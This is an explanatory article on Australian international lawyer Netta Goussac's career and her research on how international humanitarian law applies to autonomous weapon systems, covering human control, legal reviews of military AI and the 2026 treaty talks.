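# Netta Goussac: her career and her work on the law of autonomous weapons and military AI

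## Who is Netta Goussac, and how did she come to work on the law of weapons?

Netta Goussac is an Australian international lawyer who specialises in the law of weapons. She works in international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, including whom and what the parties may attack. She focuses on how IHL applies to autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. She advised the Australian Government from 2007 to 2014 and then the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of armed conflict and promotes IHL, until 2020. That year she joined the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and arms control. By May 2026 she was Special Counsel at the law firm Lexbridge and Associate Senior Researcher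 in SIPRI's Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme, according to *Netta Goussac*, her contributor biography on the ICRC's blog.

Most of her published work at SIPRI is joint, and her regular co-authors are Vincent Boulanin, a political scientist who directs the programme, and Laura Bruun, a researcher there who studies how new military technologies affect compliance with IHL. They have written together on what IHL requires of people who develop and use AWS, and on what governments should ask for when they buy AI for their armed forces. Goussac has also written alone on legal reviews, in which a state checks whether it can lawfully use a new weapon.

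A few rules of IHL come up constantly in this work. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store beside a block of flats. Under the principle of distinction, she may direct the attack at the store, which is a military objective, but never at the flats or the civilians in them. Under the principle of proportionality, she must not attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. The requirement to take precautions means she must do everything feasible to verify that the building is an ammunition store, choose a weapon and a way of using it that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. IHL also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective.

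In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) single out these obligations as particularly relevant to AWS. States have them under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and under customary law, the rules that develop from what states do and accept as binding. All of the obligations require judgement, and IHL addresses people rather than machines, so lawyers have to ask who made those judgements, and when, if a weapon picks its own targets.

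### Canberra: government service and the Arms Trade Treaty

Goussac graduated in arts and law from the University of Western Australia in 2006 and took a Master of Laws, specialising in international law, at the Australian National University (ANU) in 2009. The dates come from the ICRC's earlier *Netta Goussac* biography, written while she worked there. She also taught in ANU's Master of Laws programme as an adjunct lecturer, but her biographies don't give the years.

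She was already a government lawyer when she finished the master's degree. According to the biographical note in Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), she worked at the Australian Government's Office of International Law from 2007 to 2014. The office, part of the Attorney-General's Department, advises the whole of government on public international law, the law between states. It also handles litigation and helps negotiate treaties. Its work ranges from Antarctic law to air safety, as described in the department's *International law*.

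Goussac's area was international security law. Lawyers in that area advise on when Australia may lawfully use force, its legal obligations when sending troops abroad, counter-terrorism treaties, and disarmament, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *International security law*. Their IHL work covers rules of engagement, detention, and the means and methods of warfare. They therefore deal both with weapons Australia's own forces want to use and with treaties that restrict weapons for everyone. Such advice is normally confidential, and the only negotiation from those seven years that her public biographies name is the Arms Trade Treaty.

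That treaty sets common standards for the international trade in conventional arms, and Australia was closely involved in the talks. It had co-written the 2006 United Nations resolution that called for a treaty, and it served as a vice-chair of the committee that began preparatory meetings in New York in July 2010. The Australian Government's *National Interest Analysis* (2013) describes how the negotiations unfolded. A conference in July 2012 produced a text but failed on its last day to win the support of some key states. An Australian ambassador presided over a final conference in March 2013, where Iran, Syria and North Korea blocked consensus. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. According to a profile of Lexbridge in The Lawyer Mag, Goussac took part from 2010 to 2013, which covers the period from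 the first preparatory meeting to the vote. The profile does not describe her role, so it is unknown how much she influenced the text. She later worked to promote adherence to the treaty's standards.

The treaty's requirements for exporting states resemble the problem she took up later. An exporting state must keep a national control system covering eight categories of arms, from battle tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition and parts. It may not authorise a transfer if it knows, when it decides, that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If the transfer is not prohibited, officials must still assess whether someone could use the arms to commit or facilitate serious violations of IHL or human rights law. They must consider measures that would lower the risk, and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

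So before a weapon is transferred, a lawyer has to judge how it will be used. In a legal review, a state has to answer much the same question about its own weapons. SIPRI's 2021 biography describes Goussac's expertise as the legal frameworks for the "development, acquisition and transfer of weapons", and the Arms Trade Treaty covers transfers.

### The ICRC in the Pacific, 2014–17

Goussac joined the ICRC in 2014 as Regional Legal Adviser for the Pacific. The ICRC describes itself as neutral, impartial and independent, with a humanitarian mandate that stems from the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It is best known for work in war zones, such as visiting prisoners, but it also employs lawyers to persuade governments to join IHL treaties and carry them out. This was a large part of Goussac's job. She advised national authorities on ratifying and implementing IHL and gave legal support to the ICRC's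 own activities in the region. The regional delegation is based in Suva, Fiji, with missions in Australia and Papua New Guinea.

On 1 March 2017, Papua New Guinea's government held the first meeting of a national IHL committee, set up to examine whether the country should join more treaties, including the Additional Protocols. Lawrence Kalinoe, the justice secretary who had led the effort, argued that the country needed such laws even though it was not at war, because it sent soldiers on peacekeeping missions. The ICRC's *Papua New Guinea* (2017) reports that Goussac welcomed the committee on the ICRC's behalf and called it "a fantastic development". She argued that clear international rules reduce suffering when national rules, policies and enforcement support them. Her practice at Lexbridge also centres on putting international rules into effect nationally.

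Little of what she published in these years concerned weapons. *Filling the void*, her December 2014 article in The Strategist, was about detainees. She noted that the Geneva Conventions have more than 175 provisions on detention in wars between states, but nothing comparable for civil wars and other conflicts that involve armed groups. The ICRC had concluded that the rules for those conflicts needed strengthening. But the ICRC's *Australia* reports that, at a symposium in Canberra, she named lack of respect for IHL as the most important challenge it faced. She said the main problem was the "widespread flouting" of existing norms rather than a lack of them.

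The two statements are compatible, since someone can think that most violations break clear rules and still find a real gap in one area of the law. They show that she had no general preference for new law over existing law, or the reverse, though the debate on AWS would later divide over whether new law was needed. She was also speaking for the ICRC at the time, so these are its positions at least as much as her own.

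A third piece is closer to her later method. In 2005 the ICRC published a study that identified 161 rules of customary IHL from the practice of states, and some governments and scholars attacked its methods and results. Ten years later, Goussac (2015) defended the study in *Customary IHL*. She granted that spelling out the rules had drawn criticism, but wrote that it "can also encourage adherence". She also thought the study had probably made governments notice inconsistencies in their own approach to IHL. In much of her work at SIPRI, she starts from the same premise and presses states to explain how they interpret rules that they all say they accept.

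### The Arms Unit and the debate on autonomous weapons, 2017–20

Later in 2017 Goussac moved to the Arms Unit of the ICRC's Legal Division. Its legal advisers advise on weapons issues to support the ICRC's efforts to have states apply and develop IHL. She covered the availability of arms, also a concern of the Arms Trade Treaty, as well as new technologies of warfare and legal reviews.

Since 2017 Goussac has also taken part in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the forum in which states discuss AWS. The GGE works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. After a coalition of non-governmental organisations urged them to add a protocol banning AWS, states discussed the weapons under the convention for several years before the GGE took over the talks in 2017. In 2019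 states agreed that IHL continues to apply fully to AWS, but they could not agree on the "type and degree of human–machine interaction" that IHL requires. Human–machine interaction is the GGE's broad term for the control and judgement that people exercise over a weapon during its development and use.

States also have no agreed definition of the weapons themselves. Boulanin and colleagues supplied the working definition given earlier, which covers weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention. They leave out "lethal", a word in the GGE's mandate, because lethality depends on how people use a weapon and because a weapon can do harm without killing anyone.

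The legal worry follows from how they say an AWS works. The weapon carries a target profile, a set of preprogrammed indicators that its sensors and software can recognise, and it applies force when something in its surroundings matches. Its user may therefore not know exactly what, where or when it will strike. If the commander with the ammunition store used such a weapon, she would have to judge distinction and proportionality earlier, based on assumptions about what the area will look like when the weapon acts. If a bus full of civilians pulled up in the meantime, those assumptions would be wrong, and she might not be watching.

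Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state that has joined the protocol and is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) interprets this duty broadly to cover weapons bought off the shelf, older weapons that a state modifies, and how forces plan to use a weapon as well as its design.

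The guide sets out an order of work for the reviewer:

- look for a treaty or customary rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon;
- failing that, test its normal or expected use against the general rules, including those on indiscriminate attacks and proportionality;
- where no existing rule covers it, consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, a standard that lawyers call the Martens clause.

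A reviewer does not have to foresee every possible misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. The ICRC also argues that all states should review new weapons, whether or not they have joined the protocol, because they are barred from using illegal weapons and so must determine which ones are illegal. But Article 36 does not specify a review procedure, and the ICRC knew of only a limited number of states that had set one up.

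Goussac publicly discussed that weakness on 10 April 2018, at an event in Geneva during a GGE session. According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), which misspells her name as "Goussec", she praised Article 36 but regretted how little guidance it offers. She urged states to begin reviews early in a weapon's development and to look closely at the context of use and at empirical data. SIPRI organised the event and Boulanin chaired it, so she was already working with future colleagues two years before she joined the institute. In 2019 she published a solo article on legal reviews of AI, and in 2020 she co-wrote a joint SIPRI and ICRC report on human control over AWS.

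### SIPRI and Lexbridge, since 2020

The organisers of a 2020 machine-learning conference in Switzerland still listed Goussac as an ICRC legal adviser, in AMLD's *Netta Goussac*, but she joined SIPRI the same year. SIPRI, founded in 1966, publishes data, analysis and recommendations based on open sources. Unlike the ICRC, it has no mandate under the Geneva Conventions, and it has no duty to defend a particular reading of them. It has followed the debate on AWS since 2013, with the stated aim of making the discussion among states better informed. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded its 2021 report on AWS, and Britain's foreign ministry funded the 2023 report. In both cases the authors alone took responsibility for the contents.

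Her titles at SIPRI have changed more than once. In 2021, SIPRI's biography and the magazine Line of Defence both listed her as an Associate Senior Researcher. Her biography in the March 2023 report gives only one current post, Special Counsel at Lexbridge, although SIPRI published the report. *What does IHL Permit, Prohibit and Require?*, an episode of the podcast Law and the Future of War in which she and Bruun discussed that report, also introduced her by her Lexbridge title. She may have left SIPRI for a time, or she may have kept an affiliation that the biography omits. The dates of the changes at SIPRI and the date she joined Lexbridge are not public.

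By September 2025, when she attended a GGE session in Geneva, SIPRI listed her as a Senior Researcher. She, Bruun and their colleague Alexander Blanchard followed the debate, met state delegations and presented research comparing AWS with decision support systems, which use AI to help people choose targets. The GGE was then two years into a three-year mandate and still trying to build consensus on what characterises an AWS and what human element its use requires.

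Sources from early 2026 give different titles for Goussac at SIPRI. SIPRI's undated web page *Artificial intelligence* lists her as a Senior Researcher and was still online in that form in March. But SIPRI's *Responsible procurement of military AI* (2026), a flyer for a briefing she gave with Canada's defence department, already calls her an "Associate Senior Researcher", as does her biography of May 2026. The web page was most likely out of date. SIPRI also gave the associate title to Marta Bo, Goussac's co-author in 2023, who held research posts in The Hague and Geneva at the time. This suggests that "associate" marks a researcher with commitments elsewhere.

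Goussac also works at Lexbridge, a firm that opened in Canberra in 2015, has 17 employees and practises only public international law. Its clients are mostly governments and multilateral organisations. The Lawyer Mag's profile is flattering but specific about the firm's services, which include writing legal opinions, helping states draft the domestic laws a treaty requires, and training officials to apply those laws. Goussac has done work of this kind in the Pacific, Asia and Europe. She therefore advises states as a lawyer and makes recommendations to states as a researcher. This gives her a practical sense of what a ministry can manage. It also gives readers a reason to want to know who her clients are, but her biographies do not list them.

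Her most recent publications draw on both roles. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin 2026), published in February, covers how armed forces buy AI. In May, Bruun and Goussac (2026) warned states in *Collaboration without over-reliance* not to rely too heavily on AI suppliers to make their products lawful.

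## What did her reports with Vincent Boulanin and Laura Bruun find about autonomous weapons?

In joint reports from 2020, 2021 and 2023, Goussac and her co-authors examined how much people must do for the use of an autonomous weapon to be lawful, a question that the Group of Governmental Experts left open in 2019. They found that international humanitarian law already limits these weapons, but that states disagree about where the limits lie, largely because they interpret the same rules differently.

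Her co-authors had already worked on parts of the problem. In 2017 Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen published *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the later reports draw on to explain how AWS work. In 2022 Boulanin, Bruun and Marta Bo published a report on who is responsible for IHL violations involving an AWS.

### Three ways to control a weapon

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) is a joint SIPRI and ICRC report that Goussac wrote with Boulanin, Davison and Moa Peldán Carlsson. They asked what control people need to have over autonomous weapons, rather than starting from a definition of them, because they expected the answer to outlast any particular technology. Their main worry was also about control, because the weapon's surroundings, rather than its user, trigger the strike.

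In an invented example, a commander launches a loitering weapon at 10:00. This type of weapon circles over an area while it searches for targets, and she has set it to attack mobile military radars in a valley. It arrives at 10:10 and starts comparing its sensor data with its target profile. At 10:40 it destroys a radar. At launch, she did not know which radar it would hit, or where, or when.

The 2020 report describes three kinds of control that she could use:

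- **The weapon's parameters of use.** She can restrict it to radars, confine it to the valley, choose a small warhead and have it shut down after an hour.
- **The environment.** She can pick a valley where no civilians live, or keep them out while the weapon is active.
- **Human–machine interaction.** She can watch over a video link and call the weapon off.

The authors thought that AWS need a combination of these controls. Controls can reduce the uncertainty or compensate for it, but not remove it, and some will not always be available. For example, AWS appeal to militaries partly because they can work where the enemy jams communications. If the commander loses her video link, she has to rely more on the limits she set beforehand and on the valley being empty.

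Boulanin and colleagues concluded that the law requires enough control for a user to have "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an attack and to be able to limit them. They added that ethics might demand more, especially for weapons that target people. Goussac told the magazine Line of Defence that the type and degree of control had "always been the difficult question", and that the measures offered practical guidance on it. She and her co-authors wanted states to base any international limits on these measures, and to write the limits as duties for people rather than technical fixes. They left open whether the limits should be new rules, standards or best practices.

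### Foresee, administer, trace

After their work on practical measures, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac examined the law behind them. They held online discussions with experts in June 2020 and published the results in June 2021, to map the legal issues rather than give legal advice. They concluded that respecting international humanitarian law depends on three abilities.

People must be able to reliably foresee whether the weapon's effects would break the law. If nobody can sufficiently foresee what the loitering weapon will do over the valley, using it would most likely be unlawful. People must also be able to administer its operation in line with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Finally, they must be able to trace what it did back to the people responsible, because otherwise nobody could establish whether a state or an individual should answer for a violation.

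Each of these raises further questions, which the authors sorted into four dimensions. In the invented case, they would look something like this:

| Dimension | A question about the loitering weapon |
|---|---|
| Who (personal) | Does responsibility rest with the commander alone, or also with those who planned the mission and configured the weapon? |
| What (material) | Which legal judgements, if any, may she leave to the software? |
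| When (temporal) | Is a judgement she made at 10:00 still good at 10:40? |
| Where (geographical) | How large an area can one judgement cover? |

Goussac, Boulanin and Bruun found no general answer in IHL to how much human–machine interaction a lawful attack needs. They traced much of the disagreement to two readings of IHL. Under the first, IHL regulates effects, so armed forces may use any mix of people and machines if the expected and actual results are lawful. Under the second, it also requires people to make certain evaluations and judgements. They did not choose between the two readings.

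### Do only effects matter?

The case for the effects reading starts from Bruun and colleagues' 2023 finding that no treaty or customary rule of IHL appears to stop people from relying on autonomous functions when they carry out their obligations. The United States and Britain argue that distinction, proportionality and precautions permit a great deal of reliance, provided that decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. If the technology and the circumstances allow, a commander can exercise her judgement well before the strike. Some states and experts add that autonomous functions could improve compliance, for instance by helping her spot gaps in her information about a target. This can become a humanitarian argument, because if a weapon could tell a radar from a bus more reliably than a tired soldier can, requiring the soldier's judgement might lead to more civilian deaths.

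Supporters of the human judgement reading can also point out that Additional Protocol I gives the duty to take precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. Several rules depend on concepts that no sensor can measure, such as whether civilian harm would be "excessive". To program a weapon to decide that, someone would have to put numbers on civilian lives and on military advantage, perhaps long before anyone knew the circumstances of the attack. A machine also can't be held responsible for a violation. As one expert told the authors, "the law does not bite on machines". Some states and the ICRC also rely on the Martens clause. On this view, a person has to make the judgement reasonably close in time to the attack, because an earlier judgement may no longer hold.

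The difference between the readings would be clearest if the technology improved. If only effects matter, many of today's limits on AWS are technical and better sensors would remove them, whereas a requirement for human judgement would keep some limits in place however good the sensors became. But few of the people involved seem to think that only effects matter. Even the American and British position includes human agency, and the experts whom Bruun, Bo and Goussac consulted broadly agreed that nobody could fully automate compliance. The Protocol's wording supports the experts on this point, but it doesn't settle how long before a strike a person may decide, which is much of what states still dispute.

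### What IHL permits, prohibits and requires

The authors' evidence for this agreement came from states' proposals to the GGE and from a workshop in Stockholm on 10–11 November 2022, attended by 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities. The authors acknowledged that space was limited, some smaller governments could not spare a legal adviser, and everyone had to work in English. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may report what people said but not who said it. So when the authors attribute a view to "several" participants, readers can't check whether those were, say, all lawyers from allied armed forces. Britain funded the study and is one of the states whose positions it covers, though the authors set out the opposing arguments in detail.

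Bruun and colleagues found agreement that IHL permits people to rely on AWS, within limits, to inform, support and carry out parts of their targeting decisions. The duty to presume that someone is a civilian in case of doubt got particular attention. Most participants, perhaps all, thought programmers might be able to encode doubt in a weapon, but they wanted such code to add a safeguard rather than replace a person's decision.

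IHL prohibits an AWS that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The participants agreed that this rules out "predictably unpredictable" weapons, such as one that attacks everything that moves. They disagreed about weapons that keep learning after deployment. A handful considered these indiscriminate by nature, because a user could not assess a system that had changed since its tests. A few others replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable, if the armed forces had first tested and reviewed that capability.

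Most also thought that the type of target matters. A tank is always a military objective because of its nature, but a bridge or a public building is one only while its location, purpose or use makes it one. The commander's radars are among the easier cases.

Even with radars, the lawyers could not agree on what a "specific military objective" is. The phrase has traditionally meant one person or object that the attacker has identified. Some participants thought it could also cover a class of objectives, so "military radars in this valley" might be specific enough. The United States has argued that a commander may use a weapon to engage specific targets she did not know about when she activated it. It accepts some uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike, as long as the weapon only strikes targets that fit its target profile and are within a set area.

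Others objected that Additional Protocol I forbids attackers to treat several separate military objectives as one. If that rule applies here, an AWS that attacks several radars on one mission might be unlawful. But the rule deals with bombardment of a city, town, village or other area with a similar concentration of civilians, so it seems a stronger argument against using the weapon over a town than over an empty valley. It doesn't show that a class of targets can never be specific enough. Neither side could find an answer in the standard legal commentaries, which don't explain how specific a military objective has to be.

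The common view among participants was that IHL requires users to be able to reasonably foresee and limit the effects of an attack. Participants thought users should know what the weapon might attack, what would make it strike and how its surroundings could affect it. They thought users should also know how and when they can intervene, what affects whether the attack is lawful, and how likely the weapon is to malfunction or misidentify a target. Several thought it unrealistic to expect users to have deep technical knowledge of the programming.

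IHL does not require absolute certainty or set a maximum failure rate. States and experts seemed to agree that unintended harm is not a violation if it came from a fault that no one intended or foresaw and the attacker had taken enough care. They had not settled how much care is enough. Without a standard for this, it is hard to tell an accident from a violation, and an armed force could describe one as the other.

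### When does the attack begin?

The loitering weapon's flight also raises the problem of when the attack began, since the commander pressed the button at 10:00 and the violence came at 10:40. Many IHL rules apply to "an attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence".

According to Bruun and colleagues, one could argue that an attack begins as early as when the activated weapon starts trying to match sensor data to its target profile, here at 10:10, or as late as when it applies force, at 10:40. The United States considers that activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one, but some workshop participants held that "every shot is an attack".

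The difference matters if the weapon can strike more than once. Suppose it destroys a second radar at 10:50. If every shot is an attack, the second strike needs its own legal assessment and precautions. If both strikes belong to one larger attack, the commander could argue that her original assessment covered both.

Her obligations begin before the attack, however. She has to verify the targets and choose a suitable weapon before 10:00, and she must take constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. It is harder to say what she must still be able to do after launch.

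Suppose an ambulance parks beside the radar at 10:30. An attacker has a duty to call off an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm, and several states infer from this that a person must be involved in real time, while the weapon is applying force. Germany has argued that people need not exercise physical control at all times if they have sufficient assurance that the weapon will behave foreseeably and lawfully. It also considers that a weapon may deactivate itself. But self-deactivation would protect the ambulance only if the designers had thought of ambulances and the sensors recognised this one.

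The participants also disagreed about the designers' role. Some argued that states must develop weapons that let users cancel an attack, since otherwise the duty to cancel would mean little. Others regarded such a fail-safe as just a characteristic that a commander considers when she chooses a weapon. On that view, she could lawfully use a weapon without one in limited circumstances, perhaps in an empty valley.

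Goussac, Boulanin and Bruun's main recommendation was that states work through concrete scenarios together, because so many of these answers depend on context. States could then compare how they interpret the law on the same facts, and separate what they think it forbids from what they would avoid for ethical or policy reasons.

### From reading the law to negotiating a treaty

Goussac returned to these disagreements in 2025 in *The Interpretation and Application of IHL in Relation to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written with Magdalena Pacholska for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They summarised the public views of states, scholars and other experts. Everyone started from the premise that IHL applies, but the contributions differed so much in form and content that they found them hard to compare. States often listed measures to protect civilians without specifying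 whether IHL required them, so negotiators can't tell from such a list whether a state is describing a legal duty or a policy it could drop. That September, Goussac also published *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* with Alexander Blanchard.

Others have since used scenarios too. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) announced a collection of realistic ones for states to use in their deliberations.

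In May 2021, after Goussac had left, the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules rather than only interpret existing law. It explained its legal reasoning in a position paper first published in October 2025. Since a commander cannot know which strike an AWS will carry out, she has to assess in advance every strike it could carry out anywhere in the area while it is active. For the loitering weapon, that means every radar in the valley and anything that might foreseeably come near one. The ICRC argues that no one can do this without strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

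The ICRC therefore proposes banning autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and all those that target people. For others, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require effective human supervision. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, its June 2026 appeal to states, adds that the ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

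The ICRC's proposed restrictions closely match the three kinds of control in the 2020 report. The main difference is that the ICRC wants a treaty to make them binding, while Goussac's reports of 2020, 2021 and 2023 leave the choice of policy to states. Someone who accepted all their findings could still oppose a treaty, arguing that commanders need flexible rules because so much depends on context. The ICRC's best answer is that armed forces have so far mostly used AWS against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and under supervision, but that these constraints are loosening. If so, armed forces may use AWS with fewer constraints while states try to agree on every point of interpretation.

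States had a chance to start negotiating in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames Russia and the United States for the weakened agreement to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes it to opposition from big arms producers such as these two countries.

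By Thursday, a draft suggested that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". Even that would have been difficult, because states still disagree about what existing law requires. In the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*), and any one of them can still block a treaty.

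## What does she think legal reviews of military AI can and cannot do?

Goussac thinks that every state should review whether it can use military AI lawfully before fielding it, but that these legal reviews cannot settle what the law ought to allow. She has held both views since at least 2019. A legal review is one of the few safeguards a state can apply alone while governments argue about a treaty.

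### The safety net of 2019

In *Safety net or tangled web* (2019), written while she was at the ICRC, Goussac called legal reviews "a potent safeguard" against AI weapons that cannot comply with IHL. She argued that an AI weapon beyond human control would be unlawful by its nature, and that a review would make this evident. But few states seemed to be conducting reviews. More than 100 had developed or acquired weapons in the previous year, and fewer than 20 had a publicly known review mechanism.

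She expected AI to make legal reviews harder. Software is easier to change than a gun, so reviews would be needed more often. If a weapon kept learning after activation, its earlier review would become invalid as soon as the weapon was in the field. Reviewers also have to foresee a weapon's effects, but machine-learning systems often produce outputs without explanation, and testers can't simulate everything a battlefield will contain. Goussac thought traditional testing would not suit these weapons. She asked how predictable and reliable they had to be, and found no clear answer in IHL.

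If a reviewer doubts that a commander could still make the judgements international humanitarian law requires, the reviewer can refuse approval or impose conditions that limit the weapon's autonomy. But Goussac added that reviews cannot replace international agreement on limits to autonomy in selecting and attacking targets.

### What to review, when and by whom

In their 2021 report for SIPRI, Boulanin and colleagues turned these difficulties into questions for states. They left most of the questions open, but recommended that reviewers consider the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The United States and some scholars doubt that a weapon's lawfulness depends on these rules. They argue that soldiers can use most weapons lawfully in some situations, and that a reviewer may assume they will. Boulanin and colleagues found it questionable to separate the lawfulness of AWS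 from how they are used, because designers build part of the targeting judgement into the weapon long before an attack.

Reviewers must also decide what they are testing. They could ask whether the weapon itself can distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or whether it lets its user do so. A very accurate weapon that gave its user almost no information might pass the first test and fail the second. The choice depends on whether IHL regulates only effects or also requires human judgement.

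Article 36 doesn't say who should carry out the review. A lawyer needs technical help to review an autonomous weapon, and states that import weapons often have less of it than states that build them. Some states and experts think a reviewer may rely on the manufacturer's documents, while the ICRC recommends independent evidence. Simulations are cheaper than independent tests and can cover more situations, but they can't include every variable.

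Several states had told the GGE that a weapon must not learn to override limits set by its commander. They had said much less about the more likely case of armed forces retraining a target-recognition system between operations.

Boulanin and colleagues also asked whether an AWS that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time could pass a review. Practitioners said this depends on the case, and that reviewers increasingly "yellow-light" systems, approving them only under certain conditions. Some people would compare the weapon with a human soldier, and others would tolerate fewer failures from a machine.

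Even a good legal review would not guarantee that a weapon is used lawfully. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. With autonomous weapons, the adviser's work starts to overlap with the reviewer's. Goussac and her co-authors warned that each might leave a problem to the other, and suggested guidelines on who is responsible for what.

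### Sydney and the good practices

Goussac then worked on these problems with a group based largely in Australia. Its members include Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland and a director of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS), and Damian Copeland, a colonel who has written widely on reviewing AWS.

The Australian Defence Force held a first expert meeting in Sydney in March 2023. To prepare for it, researchers read the written submissions that states had made to the GGE since 2013. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski write in *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024) that states' positions on legal reviews had hardly developed in that time. Their work was published by the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US military academy at West Point. The researchers drew 18 points for discussion from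 the submissions, and participants at the meeting turned them into 30 "elements of possible good practice".

Later in 2023 the GGE agreed by consensus that a review of an AWS should consider the weapon's technical performance, intended use, and possible tasks and types of target, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*. Each state could still decide how its reviewers should do this.

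The Defence Force's Directorate of Operations and International Law convened the second Sydney meeting, held on 16–18 April 2024, and Copeland chaired it. Experts came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Officials spent the first day describing how their countries conduct reviews. Renato Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja, Natalia Jevglevskaja and Goussac wrote the report, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024) reproduces its summary.

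The experts discussed vocabulary, including whether "legal review" means a process or its outcome. They also discussed how reviews fit with other processes, whether to review methods of warfare differently from weapons, and which disciplines to involve. The remaining themes were the security of AWS, the role of industry, and how much states should tell each other.

Wolf and colleagues hoped that sharing such information would build confidence between states. But they described the participants as "like-minded", and neither China nor Russia was among them. The eight governments can learn a lot from each other's procedures, but rival states have less confidence in each other to begin with. Australia did, however, take the work to a wider audience. It submitted a paper on the meetings to the GGE in August 2024, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it among the session's documents. Australia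 also convened a third meeting with APILS in Geneva in March 2025, which APILS summarises in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

APILS released a draft of *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons* in August 2024. A year later Goussac and Liivoja, who were developing it with Copeland, Jevglevskaja, Sanders and Wolf, still described it as forthcoming. The final version does not seem to have appeared since.

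Goussac and Liivoja previewed some of the thinking behind it in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), a Lieber Institute post based on a talk Goussac gave at a conference on cyber conflict in Tallinn. They argued that if a reviewer finds the normal use of a system would be unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favour of using it. If the reviewer finds it lawful, officials may still reject it on ethical, technical or policy grounds. Goussac and Liivoja also wanted states that speed up procurement to plan where reviews fit, so that the faster process doesn't leave reviews out.

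They also recommended Copeland's "functional approach". Lawyers can spend a long time arguing over whether something is a "weapon, means or method of warfare". Under Copeland's approach, they would list what the system does, ask whether international law regulates any of those functions, and check that the state can comply. For example, a narrow reading of Article 36 might exempt an uncrewed boat built only for surveillance, because it harms nobody. But if its software picks out ships for someone else to attack, a reviewer using Copeland's approach would examine that function, and might also check the boat's navigation against the law of the sea.

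### Does international law require a review?

In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, a July 2026 post, Goussac and Liivoja called legal reviews "essential but insufficient". The post summarises their chapter for a forthcoming Oxford University Press book on AI and international law in armed conflict.

They consider reviews essential partly because the law requires them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to the protocol to conduct reviews, but the United States and Israel are not parties. Both review weapons as a matter of national policy, without accepting that they are legally obliged to.

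Article 36 might still bind states that have not joined the Protocol if it has become customary law. This is hard to prove because when nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently of it, a problem lawyers call the Baxter paradox. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, finds the evidence weak. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to conduct reviews, a figure he takes from a 2019 article. The United States has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel praises reviews but does not call them a duty.

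Goussac and Liivoja try to address this problem through Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which practically every state has joined. The article requires states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. They argue that a state that fields military AI without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. Common Article 1 also isn't limited to new weapons or to the period before use, so it suits software that is not obviously a weapon or that changes after it enters service.

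Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review before a state fields a weapon, but he considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36. Under Article 36, a party to the Protocol must start its review when it first studies a weapon, and must check the weapon against all the international law that binds the state. Common Article 1 covers only IHL and, on his reading, requires a review only before fielding. Quoting Jevglevskaja, he calls the idea that the two duties are identical "fallacious".

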